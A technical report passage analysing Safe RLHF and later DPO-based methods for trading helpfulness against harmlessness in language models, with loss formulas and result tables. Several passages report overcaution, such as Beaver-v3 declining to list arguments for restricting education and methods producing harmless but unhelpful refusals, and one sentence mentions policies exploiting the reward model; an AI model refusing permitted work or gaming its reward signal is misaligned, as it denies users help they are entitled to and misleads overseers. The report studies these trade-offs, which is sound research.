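The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels together. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful of two answers and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\right) + \log \sigma\left(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

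The first expectation is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above the cost of the other. The second is a classification term that pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of −2 adds about 2.13.

Dai and colleagues show that the classification term is also a Bradley–Terry loss. They introduce a virtual response $y_0$ that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The Bradley–Terry probability that a real response $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is then $\sigma(C(x,y) - 0) = \sigma(C(x,y))$. An unsafe label works like a comparison in which $y$ was judged more harmful than $y_0$, and a safe label like one in which it was judged less harmful. The construction also gives the cost scale a rough meaning: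 a cost of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of an unsafe label, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

When the cost model was trained on rankings alone, without the classification term, it correctly identified answers as safe or unsafe only 55.4% of the time, compared with 95.62% for the full model in the first round. It also ranked pairs less accurately, at 69.5% against 74.47%. Its costs for safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold separated them.

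The rankings also matter. Ji and colleagues trained two models whose cost came only from safety classifiers. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the better of the two to Alpaca-7B on harmlessness for 64.50% of prompts, compared with 82.57% for Safe RLHF. A classifier mostly indicates whether an answer is safe, and Dai and colleagues argue that the rankings show how to improve it.

The safe/unsafe label does not distinguish a mildly rude answer from dangerous instructions. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset from the same group, has 19 harm categories and adds three levels of severity.

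### Training against the limit

Dai and colleagues replace a limit on every response's cost with a limit on the average cost, and add an adjustable margin. In this report's notation, the constraint is $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ (the paper writes the limit as $-d$). They set $d$ to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the second and third. Their conference slides describe the margin as a way to overshoot the constraint. If the spread of costs stays the same, a lower average leaves fewer responses with costs above zero, but it doesn't guarantee any particular share of safe responses.

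The multiplier follows this rule:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k \left(\bar{C}_k - d\right)$$

Here $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive and makes its percentage change proportional to $\lambda$ itself. In the first round $\alpha$ was 0.01, so with the average cost 2 points above the limit, $\lambda$ grows by about 2% per step when it is 1 and about 10% when it is 5.

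The rule also makes $\lambda$ fall slowly when it is small. If the average cost stays 3 points below the limit, $\lambda$ drops from 1 to about 0.25 in 100 steps and to about 0.1 in 300. Training therefore still penalizes cost after the policy has met the limit. The published training curve for Beaver-v1 covers about 300 steps, and its cost axis extends down to −6, so the average cost probably fell well below the limit of 0. If it did, Beaver-v1 gave up some helpfulness for safety that the constraint didn't require.

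Between changes to $\lambda$, PPO updates the policy to maximize reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Dai and colleagues divide this objective by $1+\lambda$ so that updates don't grow as $\lambda$ rises. They also add a supervised loss on the Alpaca instruction data, weighted by $\gamma$, to keep the model close to what it had already learned.

Lagrangian algorithms are sensitive to the starting value and step size of $\lambda$, according to *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, the Peking group's software library for safe reinforcement learning. Large values can lead to low reward and small ones to broken constraints.

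### Results from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

Human annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers on the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. GPT-4 and human judges also rated Beaver-v3 higher on helpfulness. The table gives its Elo gains over Alpaca-7B and the win rates they imply.

| Judge | Helpfulness gain | Implied win rate | Harmlessness gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
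| GPT-4 | +244.91 | 80% | +268.31 | 82% |
| Human | +363.86 | 89% | +237.98 | 80% |

The two kinds of judge agree on the direction of both changes, but differ by about 119 points on the size of the helpfulness gain.

Safe RLHF made the model both safer and much more helpful than the starting model, Alpaca-7B, which had a lot of room to improve because it had not been through RLHF. Training on helpfulness alone might have raised the helpfulness score further, but Dai and colleagues report no three-round run of that kind, so the total loss of helpfulness from the constraint remains unknown.

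The figures also depend on the evaluation prompts. Dai and colleagues wrote some of them to cover the 14 harm categories, took others from public datasets, and added 10% of the prompts from each round of red-teaming, in which researchers tried to provoke harmful answers. The harmful-response rate of 2.45% was therefore measured on deliberately difficult prompts, and ordinary users would probably see fewer harmful answers. The helpfulness ratings come from the same kind of prompts, so they are little evidence of whether the model got better or worse at tasks such as programming.

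The red-teaming prompts also make Beaver-v3 look somewhat better relative to Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. Researchers added prompts that had succeeded against the latest model at the time, such as a request for a Python program that judges government officials by race. A test set containing those prompts includes known failures of the two earlier models, but no failures selected the same way for Beaver-v3.

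How the answers are sampled also affects how safe they are. Ji and colleagues show several unsafe answers from their Safe RLHF model at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which allows a fair amount of randomness. They found that lowering the temperature to 0.001, where the model nearly always picks its most likely next token, made its answers considerably safer.

A model can also become less harmful by refusing too much. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which proposes an alternative method, reports that Safe RLHF often produces exaggerated safety behaviour, meaning harmless but unhelpful responses. One of Dai and colleagues' own examples may show this. Asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 lists some, while Beaver-v3 declines and argues for open access. They present the second answer as an improvement, but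 a student preparing for a debate might prefer the first. The average helpfulness score can rise even if some users get worse answers like this.

### Why the three Beaver models are not a frontier

On the paper's Elo plots, the path from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 runs upwards and to the right, so Beaver-v3 scores higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The two models can't be on the same Pareto frontier, because moving along a frontier raises one score only by lowering the other.

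A developer would trace a frontier by changing only the cost limit and keeping the data, scoring models and training settings fixed, but nearly everything changed between the Beaver rounds.

| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Red-teaming prompts among them | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
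| Pairs with both responses unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Cost limit | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight γ on instruction data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Reward model: ranking accuracy | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
| Cost model: ranking accuracy | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model: safe/unsafe accuracy | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

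The change of reference model could raise both scores without any change in the limit. Each round penalises the policy only for moving away from the previous round's model, so the distance from Alpaca-7B can keep growing. Suppose for simplicity that the scores, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ stayed the same, and that each round reached its exact optimum. Each round would then multiply the probability of a response by another factor of $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$, before normalising. After three rounds the policy would be

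$$\pi_3(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{Alpaca}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{3(r-\lambda c)}{\beta}\right)$$

A single round with a third of the KL penalty would produce the same policy. Some of the improvement across the three rounds may come from this weaker effective penalty, and some from the new data. The falling weight on the instruction data also lets the policy change more.

Even the limits are hard to compare, because each round had its own cost model. Dai and colleagues also began penalising large scores in the second round, which tends to shrink the scale. A cost of −3 may not correspond to the same answers under both models.

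To compare the models on the same scale, Dai and colleagues trained one reward model and one cost model on data from all three rounds and used them to score every model's answers. Costs fell sharply in the first round, and unsafe answers became rarer in the second. In the third, most answers stayed safe while rewards rose. Dai and colleagues attribute this last shift to the adaptive multiplier, which stops pushing the policy towards safety once it is safe enough. That is plausible, but the third round also had a new reference model and four passes over the prompts instead of three, and both responses were already safe in 83% of its labelled pairs.

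### The comparison with fixed weights

The closest thing to a frontier in the paper is a plot of seven models, each trained with a different fixed weight on cost (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100). The paper calls this method reward shaping. An eighth point shows Safe RLHF, which uses an adaptive multiplier instead. The axes show how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to Alpaca-7B's, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness.

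Dai and colleagues conclude that weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one quality too much at the expense of the other. They also conclude that weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. The plot includes a dashed line through the fixed-weight results. The caption calls this line an asymptotic curve but gives no formula.

The fixed-weight models show a real trade-off. All eight points are measured against the same opponent, and the fixed weights span a factor of 10,000. The model with a weight of 0.01 is a reasonable stand-in for the unconstrained optimum, because a cost difference of 10 points changes its combined score by only 0.1. The gap in helpfulness between this model and the others is the paper's closest measure of the price of safety against the second baseline. The text gives no win rates for individual points, so the gap can only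 be read off the plot.

*BeaverTails* reports results for a Safe RLHF model that is probably Beaver-v1. Its reward and cost models have almost exactly the same accuracies as Beaver-v1's, although neither paper states that the two are identical. GPT-4 preferred this model to Alpaca-7B on 85.57% of prompts for helpfulness and 82.57% for harmlessness. For a model trained with ordinary PPO on single overall preferences, the figures were 65.07% and 68.64%. This comparison favours separate labels, but the adaptive multiplier may explain some or all of the gain, since the single-preference model had neither. The 85.57% helpfulness figure is also higher than the 80% GPT-4 win rate implied by Beaver-v3's Elo gain. The two evaluations may have used different prompts or scoring.

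The plot has a single Safe RLHF point, so it can't show how much helpfulness the adaptive method loses as the limit tightens. To measure that, Dai and colleagues would have had to train the method at several limits, say 2, 0, −3 and −6, with everything else fixed. The plot also omits average costs, so readers can't check which of the eight models met the limit.

The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars. Reinforcement learning results can vary between runs, so Safe RLHF's lead over the weights of 1 and 2 might be within that variation. The grid of weights is also fairly coarse. In theory some fixed weight should match the adaptive method, and the best match could lie between 2 and 5, where there are no points. Dai and colleagues don't give the final $\lambda$ of the Safe RLHF run, which would have suggested a weight to try.

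For every method, the Safe RLHF researchers compared checkpoints from different training steps, using a small human evaluation and the reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. Only the checkpoints that looked good enough went on to the full test. Applying this procedure to every method is fairer than applying it to one, and it guards against policies that have learned to exploit the reward model. But an adaptive run passes through a range of weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, which may give the researchers a wider choice of compromises between the two. The paper doesn't report how many checkpoints or settings they tried for each method.

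GPT-4's instructions blur the two axes as well. The harmlessness prompt tells it to give higher scores to responses that follow the user's instructions and provide harmless information. Once a response is safe, it should also try to be more helpful. A model that gives flat refusals could therefore lose on both axes, which would make very high weights look worse than they would under a pure measure of harm. (How reliable GPT-4 is as a judge is a separate matter.)

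Safe RLHF's advantage may still be real. The theoretical equivalence between fixed and adaptive weights holds for policies that reach their exact optimum, and these runs stopped well before that was guaranteed. With limited training, the order in which a policy learns things can affect the result. A multiplier that rises early to remove the worst answers and then falls might produce a better model than a constant weight equal to its average. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the two kinds of run may also have had different KL penalties.

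### A possible difference in the KL penalty

The difference would come from the way Safe RLHF combines its scores. In the October 2023 version of the paper, Dai and colleagues divide the KL penalty equally between reward and cost. Write $k$ for the sum, over the tokens of a response, of the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference model. The average of $k$ is the KL divergence. Training then uses the adjusted scores

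$$\hat{r} = r - \frac{\beta}{2}k, \qquad \hat{c} = c + \frac{\beta}{2}k$$

Moving away from the reference model lowers the adjusted reward and raises the adjusted cost. The combined score is

$$\hat{r} - \lambda\hat{c} = (r - \lambda c) - \frac{\beta(1+\lambda)}{2}\,k$$

So the penalty on $r - \lambda c$ has a strength of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, which increases with $\lambda$. Dividing the loss by $1+\lambda$ doesn't alter this ratio. It turns the combined score into a weighted average of reward and negative cost, with a constant penalty:

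$$\frac{\hat{r} - \lambda\hat{c}}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,k$$

(PPO clips the reward and cost parts of the loss separately, so the match with the actual updates is approximate.)

The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 has no factor of one half. There, Dai and colleagues apply the full penalty to both scores, so the strength is $\beta(1+\lambda)$. Both versions list $\beta$ as 0.1, and it isn't clear which formula describes the runs in the plot.

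For the fixed-weight runs, the paper defines the combined reward as $r - \nu c$, with weight $\nu$. If the researchers used this reward in their ordinary RLHF procedure, the penalty strength would have been 0.1 at every weight. The table compares that case with Safe RLHF at the same value of $\lambda$.

| Weight on cost | Fixed weight, ordinary penalty | Safe RLHF, 2023 formula | Safe RLHF, 2024 formula |
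|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.05 | 10.10 |

At high weights, the fixed-weight model would then be much freer to move away from Alpaca-7B. The earlier three-response example, in which $\beta$ is 1, illustrates this. With a fixed weight of 10 and an ordinary penalty, the best policy refuses more than 99.9% of the time. With $\lambda = 10$ and the 2023 formula, it refuses 81% of the time and gives the safe partial answer the other 19%.

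This mismatch could favour either method. A weaker KL penalty lets a policy reach a higher learned reward at the same learned cost, which would help the fixed-weight runs if the axes showed those scores. But the axes show GPT-4's preferences, and over-optimising the learned scores would hurt the fixed-weight runs on that measure, especially those with large weights.

The weights of 1 and 2 matter most because they came closest to Safe RLHF. Under the 2023 formula, the penalties at those weights are equal or nearly equal, so the mismatch would explain little if $\lambda$ stayed in that range. But the $\lambda$ axis on the published training curve for Beaver-v1 extends to 6, where the 2023 formula gives a strength of 0.35 and the 2024 formula gives 0.7. The effective penalty also changes with $\lambda$ during training, and no fixed-weight run with a constant $\beta$ reproduces that change.

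Neither version of the paper explains how the KL penalty entered the fixed-weight runs, so readers can't tell from the text whether the comparison was fair. Dai and colleagues list the reward-shaping code among their supplementary materials, and checking it could reveal whether those runs used an ordinary penalty. A cleaner experiment would rerun both methods with the same effective penalty. One round of training took 10 to 20 hours on an eight-GPU machine, so five cost limits with three random seeds each would take roughly 150 to 300 hours on the same machine and need no new human labels.

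## Experiments that trace the curve by sweeping the safety weight

Using reinforcement learning to train a series of models at different safety weights takes a lot of compute. Most researchers who have trained such a series used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead, which needs less. Huang and colleagues, for example, trained each of their models in about 15 hours on a single GPU.

### DPO in place of reinforcement learning

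DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy in ordinary RLHF, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels and the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. If people preferred response $y_+$ to response $y_-$, the loss for that pair is

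$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Training lowers this loss by making $y_+$ more likely and $y_-$ less likely, relative to the reference model. With enough data and a flexible enough network, DPO reaches the same policy as reinforcement learning would, without needing new samples during training.

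To trace a frontier with DPO, a developer needs comparisons that reflect $r - \lambda c$ at each weight $\lambda$, but the annotators compared responses on helpfulness and on harm separately. Methods for doing this differ mainly in how they handle that mismatch.

### Eight models from one set of stored responses

Huang and colleagues' main method, MoCAN, uses reward and cost models to create the missing comparisons. They started from the Peking group's reproduction of Alpaca-7B and took the reward and cost models from Beaver-v1. Their data came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 response pairs for training and 3,000 for testing.

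In the first stage, Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the starting model and scored them. They then chose how much safer the new model should be, on average, than the starting model, and minimised the dual function to find the safety weight $\lambda^*$ for that improvement.

The second stage trains the model once. For each pair in the training data, MoCAN computes $r - \lambda^* c$ for both responses and draws the winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. DPO then runs on these artificial labels, with $\beta = 0.1$.

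The estimate of $\lambda^*$ stabilized with about 600 prompts. It was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially when the required improvement was large. A developer with a limited budget should therefore sample more responses per prompt before adding prompts.

To trace the curve, Huang and colleagues set eight required improvements, from −1.4 to 5.4 points of cost. The negative value allows the model to become somewhat more harmful than Alpaca-7B. The table compares the predicted improvements with those of the trained models. Its last column is calculated from the published values, as explained below.

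| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain (95% interval) | Estimated fall in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 | 2.4 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 | 3.1 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 | 3.5 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 | 4.9 |

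Six of the eight predictions fall inside the measured intervals. In the other two, at weights of 0.5 and 0.9, the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. The intervals come from resampling the test results, so they don't measure how much the results of a second training run would differ.

At a safety weight of 0.35, the trained model is about as safe as Alpaca-7B, the model it started from. At lower weights, training for helpfulness makes it more harmful than it was at the start.

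Raising the safety weight $\lambda$ has diminishing returns. Going from 0.35 to 0.75 improves predicted safety by 2.7 points, but going from 1.25 to 2 adds less than 1. In theory, the rate of improvement equals the variance of cost among responses to the same prompt, divided by $\beta$. The predictions imply that this variance is about 0.74 for weights between 0.35 and 0.5, but only about 0.11 for weights between 1.25 and 2. At those higher weights, most of the model's responses to a given prompt are about equally safe, so raising the weight further has little effect.

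### The helpfulness lost as the weight rises

In Huang and colleagues' plot of the two scores, models with a higher $\lambda$ are safer and less helpful. The paper doesn't list the rewards, but the table has enough information to estimate the loss.

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the objective (reward minus the KL penalty) falls as predicted safety rises. Multiplying each step in predicted safety by the average $\lambda$ over that step and adding the results therefore gives the total fall in the objective, which is about 4.9 between the lowest and the highest weight.

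Nearly all of that must be lost reward. The predicted policies reweight 128 stored responses per prompt, so their KL divergence can't exceed $\log 128$, or about 4.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty can therefore account for at most 0.49. The predicted policies lose roughly 5 points of reward to reduce cost by 6.8 points. This estimate could be off by perhaps a point because the weights are widely spaced. The trained models can write responses outside the stored set, so their actual loss may differ.

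As the weight increases, the objective also falls more for each point of safety gained. Between weights of 0.1 and 0.75, safety improves by 4.2 points and the objective falls by 1.8, or 0.43 per point of safety. Between 0.75 and 2, safety improves by another 2.6 points and the objective falls by 3.1, or 1.19 per point, nearly three times the earlier rate.

### MoCAN against Beaver-v1 and single-goal training

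Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4-turbo to compare each model's responses with those of the starting model. They tested MoCAN models, Beaver-v1, and models trained with DPO on only the helpfulness or only the safety comparisons. Higher weights again made MoCAN models safer and less helpful. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN had the highest safety win rate of the methods tested.

This is a good result for MoCAN, but the other models are imperfect baselines. Beaver-v1 is a single model trained on different data, so it can't show how Safe RLHF would perform at other cost limits. The helpfulness-only model is the closest available stand-in for the unconstrained optimum, but it was trained on human labels, while MoCAN was trained on labels generated by the reward and cost models. The gap between them is therefore not due to the safety weight alone. A MoCAN model with $\lambda = 0$ would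 have been a cleaner baseline.

One version of the safety-only model also had a much weaker KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). When asked for help with a phishing email, it began its refusal with "I how to to suggest". This model had drifted so far that its text was no longer grammatical, so it provides little evidence about how much helpfulness is lost to safety at $\beta = 0.1$.

GPT-4-turbo's two scores come from different prompts. Huang and colleagues used the test prompts from the Safe RLHF project for safety, and a category of ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a general test of chatbots, for helpfulness. A model could therefore refuse every dangerous request without lowering its helpfulness score. The score can detect damage to everyday answers, for example from excessive caution.

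The reward and cost scores, by contrast, come from the same safety-related prompts, where a more detailed answer to a dangerous question may earn a higher reward. Helpfulness fell as $\lambda$ increased on both measures, so some of the loss affects ordinary users, in addition to the intended loss of dangerous detail.

### A straighter curve from a different starting model

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, also relabelled pairs with reward and cost models, but they adjusted $\lambda$ after each round of DPO. Their method, Constrained DPO, samples four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then raises $\lambda$ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. With a limit of 0, $\lambda$ settled at about 0.4.

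They started from Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned it on the whole BeaverTails dataset, and then trained on 15,000 BeaverTails pairs. They tested each model on 2,000 other BeaverTails prompts with five responses per prompt, using the same reward and cost models that had labelled the training data.

| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness only (λ = 0) | 6.16 | 12.45 |
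| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |

Training for helpfulness alone raised reward by 4.38. The model that met the limit of 0 kept 2.48 of that gain and lost 1.90, or 43%. The model trained with a safety weight of 1 lost 3.26 of it, or 74%. Both constrained models were still safer and more helpful than the starting model.

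This curve is almost straight, unlike MoCAN's. Reward falls by about 0.15 for each point of cost removed, both from $\lambda = 0$ to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 1.

The models may fall short of the true frontier, though. The $\lambda = 0.4$ model should maximise $r - 0.4c$, apart from the KL penalty, but it scores 4.49 on this measure while the $\lambda = 1$ model scores 6.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, exact optimisation could produce this result only if the $\lambda = 1$ model's KL divergence were at least 22 higher than the $\lambda = 0.4$ model's. Otherwise, training missed the optimum, and a better-trained model could meet the limit with a smaller loss of reward.

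A labelling shortcut may have contributed. Liu and colleagues always chose the response with the higher combined score instead of drawing the winner at random. A gap of 0.1 then counts as much as a gap of 10, so the trained policy may not match the ideal one for that $\lambda$. For the same reason, a weight of 0.4 here isn't equivalent to 0.4 in MoCAN.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method earns much higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same constraint. Both methods met the cost limit of 0, but they didn't reach the same level of safety. Even the $\lambda = 1$ model had a cost 2.2 points higher than Beaver-v1's, with a reward 2.5 points higher. Beaver-v1 also started from Alpaca-7B instead of Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model.

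The $\lambda = 0.4$ model met the limit on average cost but still gave many harmful answers. Its costs averaged −0.58 with a standard deviation of 16.7, and it gave step-by-step advice when asked how to smuggle goods across a border. The $\lambda = 1$ model answered the same question mostly by describing how to import goods legally.

### Methods that need no cost model

MoCAN and Constrained DPO depend on reward and cost models that someone else has trained. Several other methods, including a second by Huang and colleagues, use only the labelled data.

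Huang and colleagues' second method, PeCAN, first trains two models with DPO, one on the helpfulness comparisons and one on the safety comparisons. In place of a reward or safety score, it uses a response's log-probability under the corresponding model minus its log-probability under the reference model. Like MoCAN, it then finds $\lambda^*$ from stored responses, relabels the pairs and trains a final model. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in GPT-4-turbo's comparisons. Huang and colleagues think this is mainly because the log-probabilities predicted human preferences less reliably than the reward and cost models did.

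*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps. This works because $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$ is the product of $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $\exp(-\lambda c/\beta)$. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then train the resulting model $\pi_r$ for safety with a KL strength of $\beta/\lambda$. A higher safety weight $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty for moving away from the helpful model. To sweep the weight, a developer repeats only the safety step.

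SACPO's two steps can use different datasets and can come in either order. A variant called P-SACPO adjusts the balance without further training by merging the parameters of trained models. Starting from Alpaca-7B, Wachi and colleagues report better helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF. SACPO doesn't find $\lambda^*$ itself, so a developer with a particular cost limit has to search for the safety weight.

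Du and colleagues derived a very similar method, primal-dual DPO, by a different route. They also train a helpful model $\pi_r$ first. They then express cost in terms of the reward and the new policy's probabilities, and fit that expression to the harm comparisons. Their formula includes the original reference model, but those terms cancel. If $y_s$ is the safer response and $y_u$ the less safe one, the loss that remains is

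$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This is identical to SACPO's safety step when that step uses DPO, so the two methods have the same ideal result for a fixed $\lambda$. Du and colleagues' theory adds a rule for updating $\lambda$.

SafeDPO drops the weight altogether. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the stricter goal that every response should be safe. They treat an unsafe response as if its reward were minus infinity and edit the helpfulness comparisons to match:

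- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

SafeDPO then trains the model with ordinary DPO on the edited pairs. The ideal SafeDPO policy never gives an unsafe response and chooses among safe ones based only on helpfulness.

The earlier three-response example shows why this might help. With $\beta = 1$ and a weight of 1 on cost, the best policy gives the dangerous answer 9% of the time and refuses 24% of the time. The ideal SafeDPO policy never gives the dangerous answer and refuses only 12% of the time, because its objective doesn't reward lowering a safe response's cost further below zero. Its average reward is higher (0.76 against 0.60) and its average cost is lower (−1.12 against −0.97), but it moves further from the reference model, with a KL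 divergence of 0.73 instead of 0.27.

SafeDPO has one extra setting, a margin $\Delta$ that requires a safe response to beat an unsafe one by a larger amount during training. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the ideal policy, and *BSO* (2026) describes it as a heuristic. In practice, training stops before it reaches that policy, so a larger margin can still make the model safer. A series of models with different margins is not a frontier in the usual sense, because the models share the same goal and differ only in how hard training pushes against unsafe responses.

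Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the reproduced Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, then trained it with SafeDPO on the same data. They report that safety improved substantially and that helpfulness was competitive with other methods, including Safe RLHF and SACPO. They tested models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

### What changed when Beaver-v3 joined the comparison

The 2024 papers on MoCAN and Constrained DPO compared their methods with Beaver-v1. In 2025, Du and colleagues compared theirs with Beaver-v3, SACPO, P-SACPO, SafeDPO and PeCAN. They trained their four fixed-weight models ($\lambda$ from 1 to 4) from the reproduced Alpaca-7B on the PKU-SafeRLHF training data, and scored all the models with Beaver-v1's reward and cost models.

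On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, Beaver-v3 beat all four of Du and colleagues' models. The models with weights of 2, 3 and 4 did about as well as P-SACPO and better than the remaining methods. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Du and colleagues' models beat every other method, including Beaver-v3.

The lead that DPO methods had over Safe RLHF in 2024 therefore didn't hold against Beaver-v3 on safety-related prompts. Beaver-v3 was trained in three rounds with new human labels each time, while the DPO models learned from one fixed dataset, so this result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is the better optimiser.

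Small gaps between the DPO methods also call for caution. The SACPO model in this comparison used a KL strength of 0.025 in its safety step, which gives it the same ideal policy as primal-dual DPO with $\lambda = 4$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Du and colleagues report that their method outperforms SACPO, but the difference must then come from the data or from training details such as the learning rates and batch sizes, which were not the same.

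They also rated SafeDPO less favourably than its developers did. They ran it directly on Alpaca-7B, without the fine-tuning step that Kim and colleagues used, which may explain some of the difference.

Another of Du and colleagues' experiments suggests that a high weight, $\lambda = 3$, favours safety so strongly that most of the helpfulness data has little effect on the final model. At this weight, their model had a reward of 0.14 and a cost of −10.6. When they trained the helpful model on only 1% of the helpfulness comparisons, the final model's reward fell by just 0.83 and its cost fell by 1.5.

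They also varied the cost limit, training the adaptive version of their method at four limits between 1.4 and 1.6. This is in principle the most direct way to trace a frontier, but the published scores conflict with the paper's text. The text describes the model with a limit of 1.495 as much better than P-SACPO, which was roughly level with the fixed-weight models. The table gives that same model a reward of −10.0 and a cost of 3.0, both far worse than the scores of the model with a fixed weight of 3. The four points can't be used to trace a curve until someone explains the discrepancy.

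When GPT-4 rated the models' responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, Du and colleagues no longer saw a distinct trade-off, and models rated more harmless also tended to be rated more helpful. Du and colleagues note that Wachi and colleagues found the same pattern. They suggest that it arises because all the test questions are safety-sensitive and GPT-4 tends to rate safer models as more helpful. This fits Huang and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4's ratings showed a trade-off when the helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests.

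### Where the curves are flat and where they are steep

The table includes the fixed-weight runs from the Safe RLHF paper for comparison. All the models have about 7 billion parameters.

| Curve | Starting model | Training data | Points | Measure | Helpfulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights with PPO (2023) | Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF labels | 7 (λ from 0.01 to 100) | GPT-4 win rates | Plotted only; weights of 5 or more gave up too much |
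| MoCAN (2024) | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 8 (λ from 0.1 to 2) | Learned scores; GPT-4-turbo win rates | Roughly 5 reward for 6.8 cost (estimate); steepens |
| Constrained DPO (2024) | Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 15,000 BeaverTails pairs | 3 (λ = 0, 0.4, 1) | Learned scores | 3.3 reward for 21.9 cost; nearly straight |
| Primal-dual DPO (2025) | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 4 (λ from 1 to 4) | Learned scores; GPT-4 Elo | Plotted only; no clear frontier under GPT-4 |
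| SACPO, P-SACPO, SafeDPO and PeCAN, as Du and colleagues tested them | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 1 each | Learned scores; GPT-4 Elo | A single point has no slope |

Raising the safety weight lowers the learned reward on both the MoCAN and Constrained DPO curves, but by different amounts. Averaged over each curve, reward falls by about 0.7 points with MoCAN and 0.15 with Constrained DPO for each point of cost removed. Both papers appear to use the same reward and cost models, so a difference in units probably doesn't explain the nearly fivefold gap.

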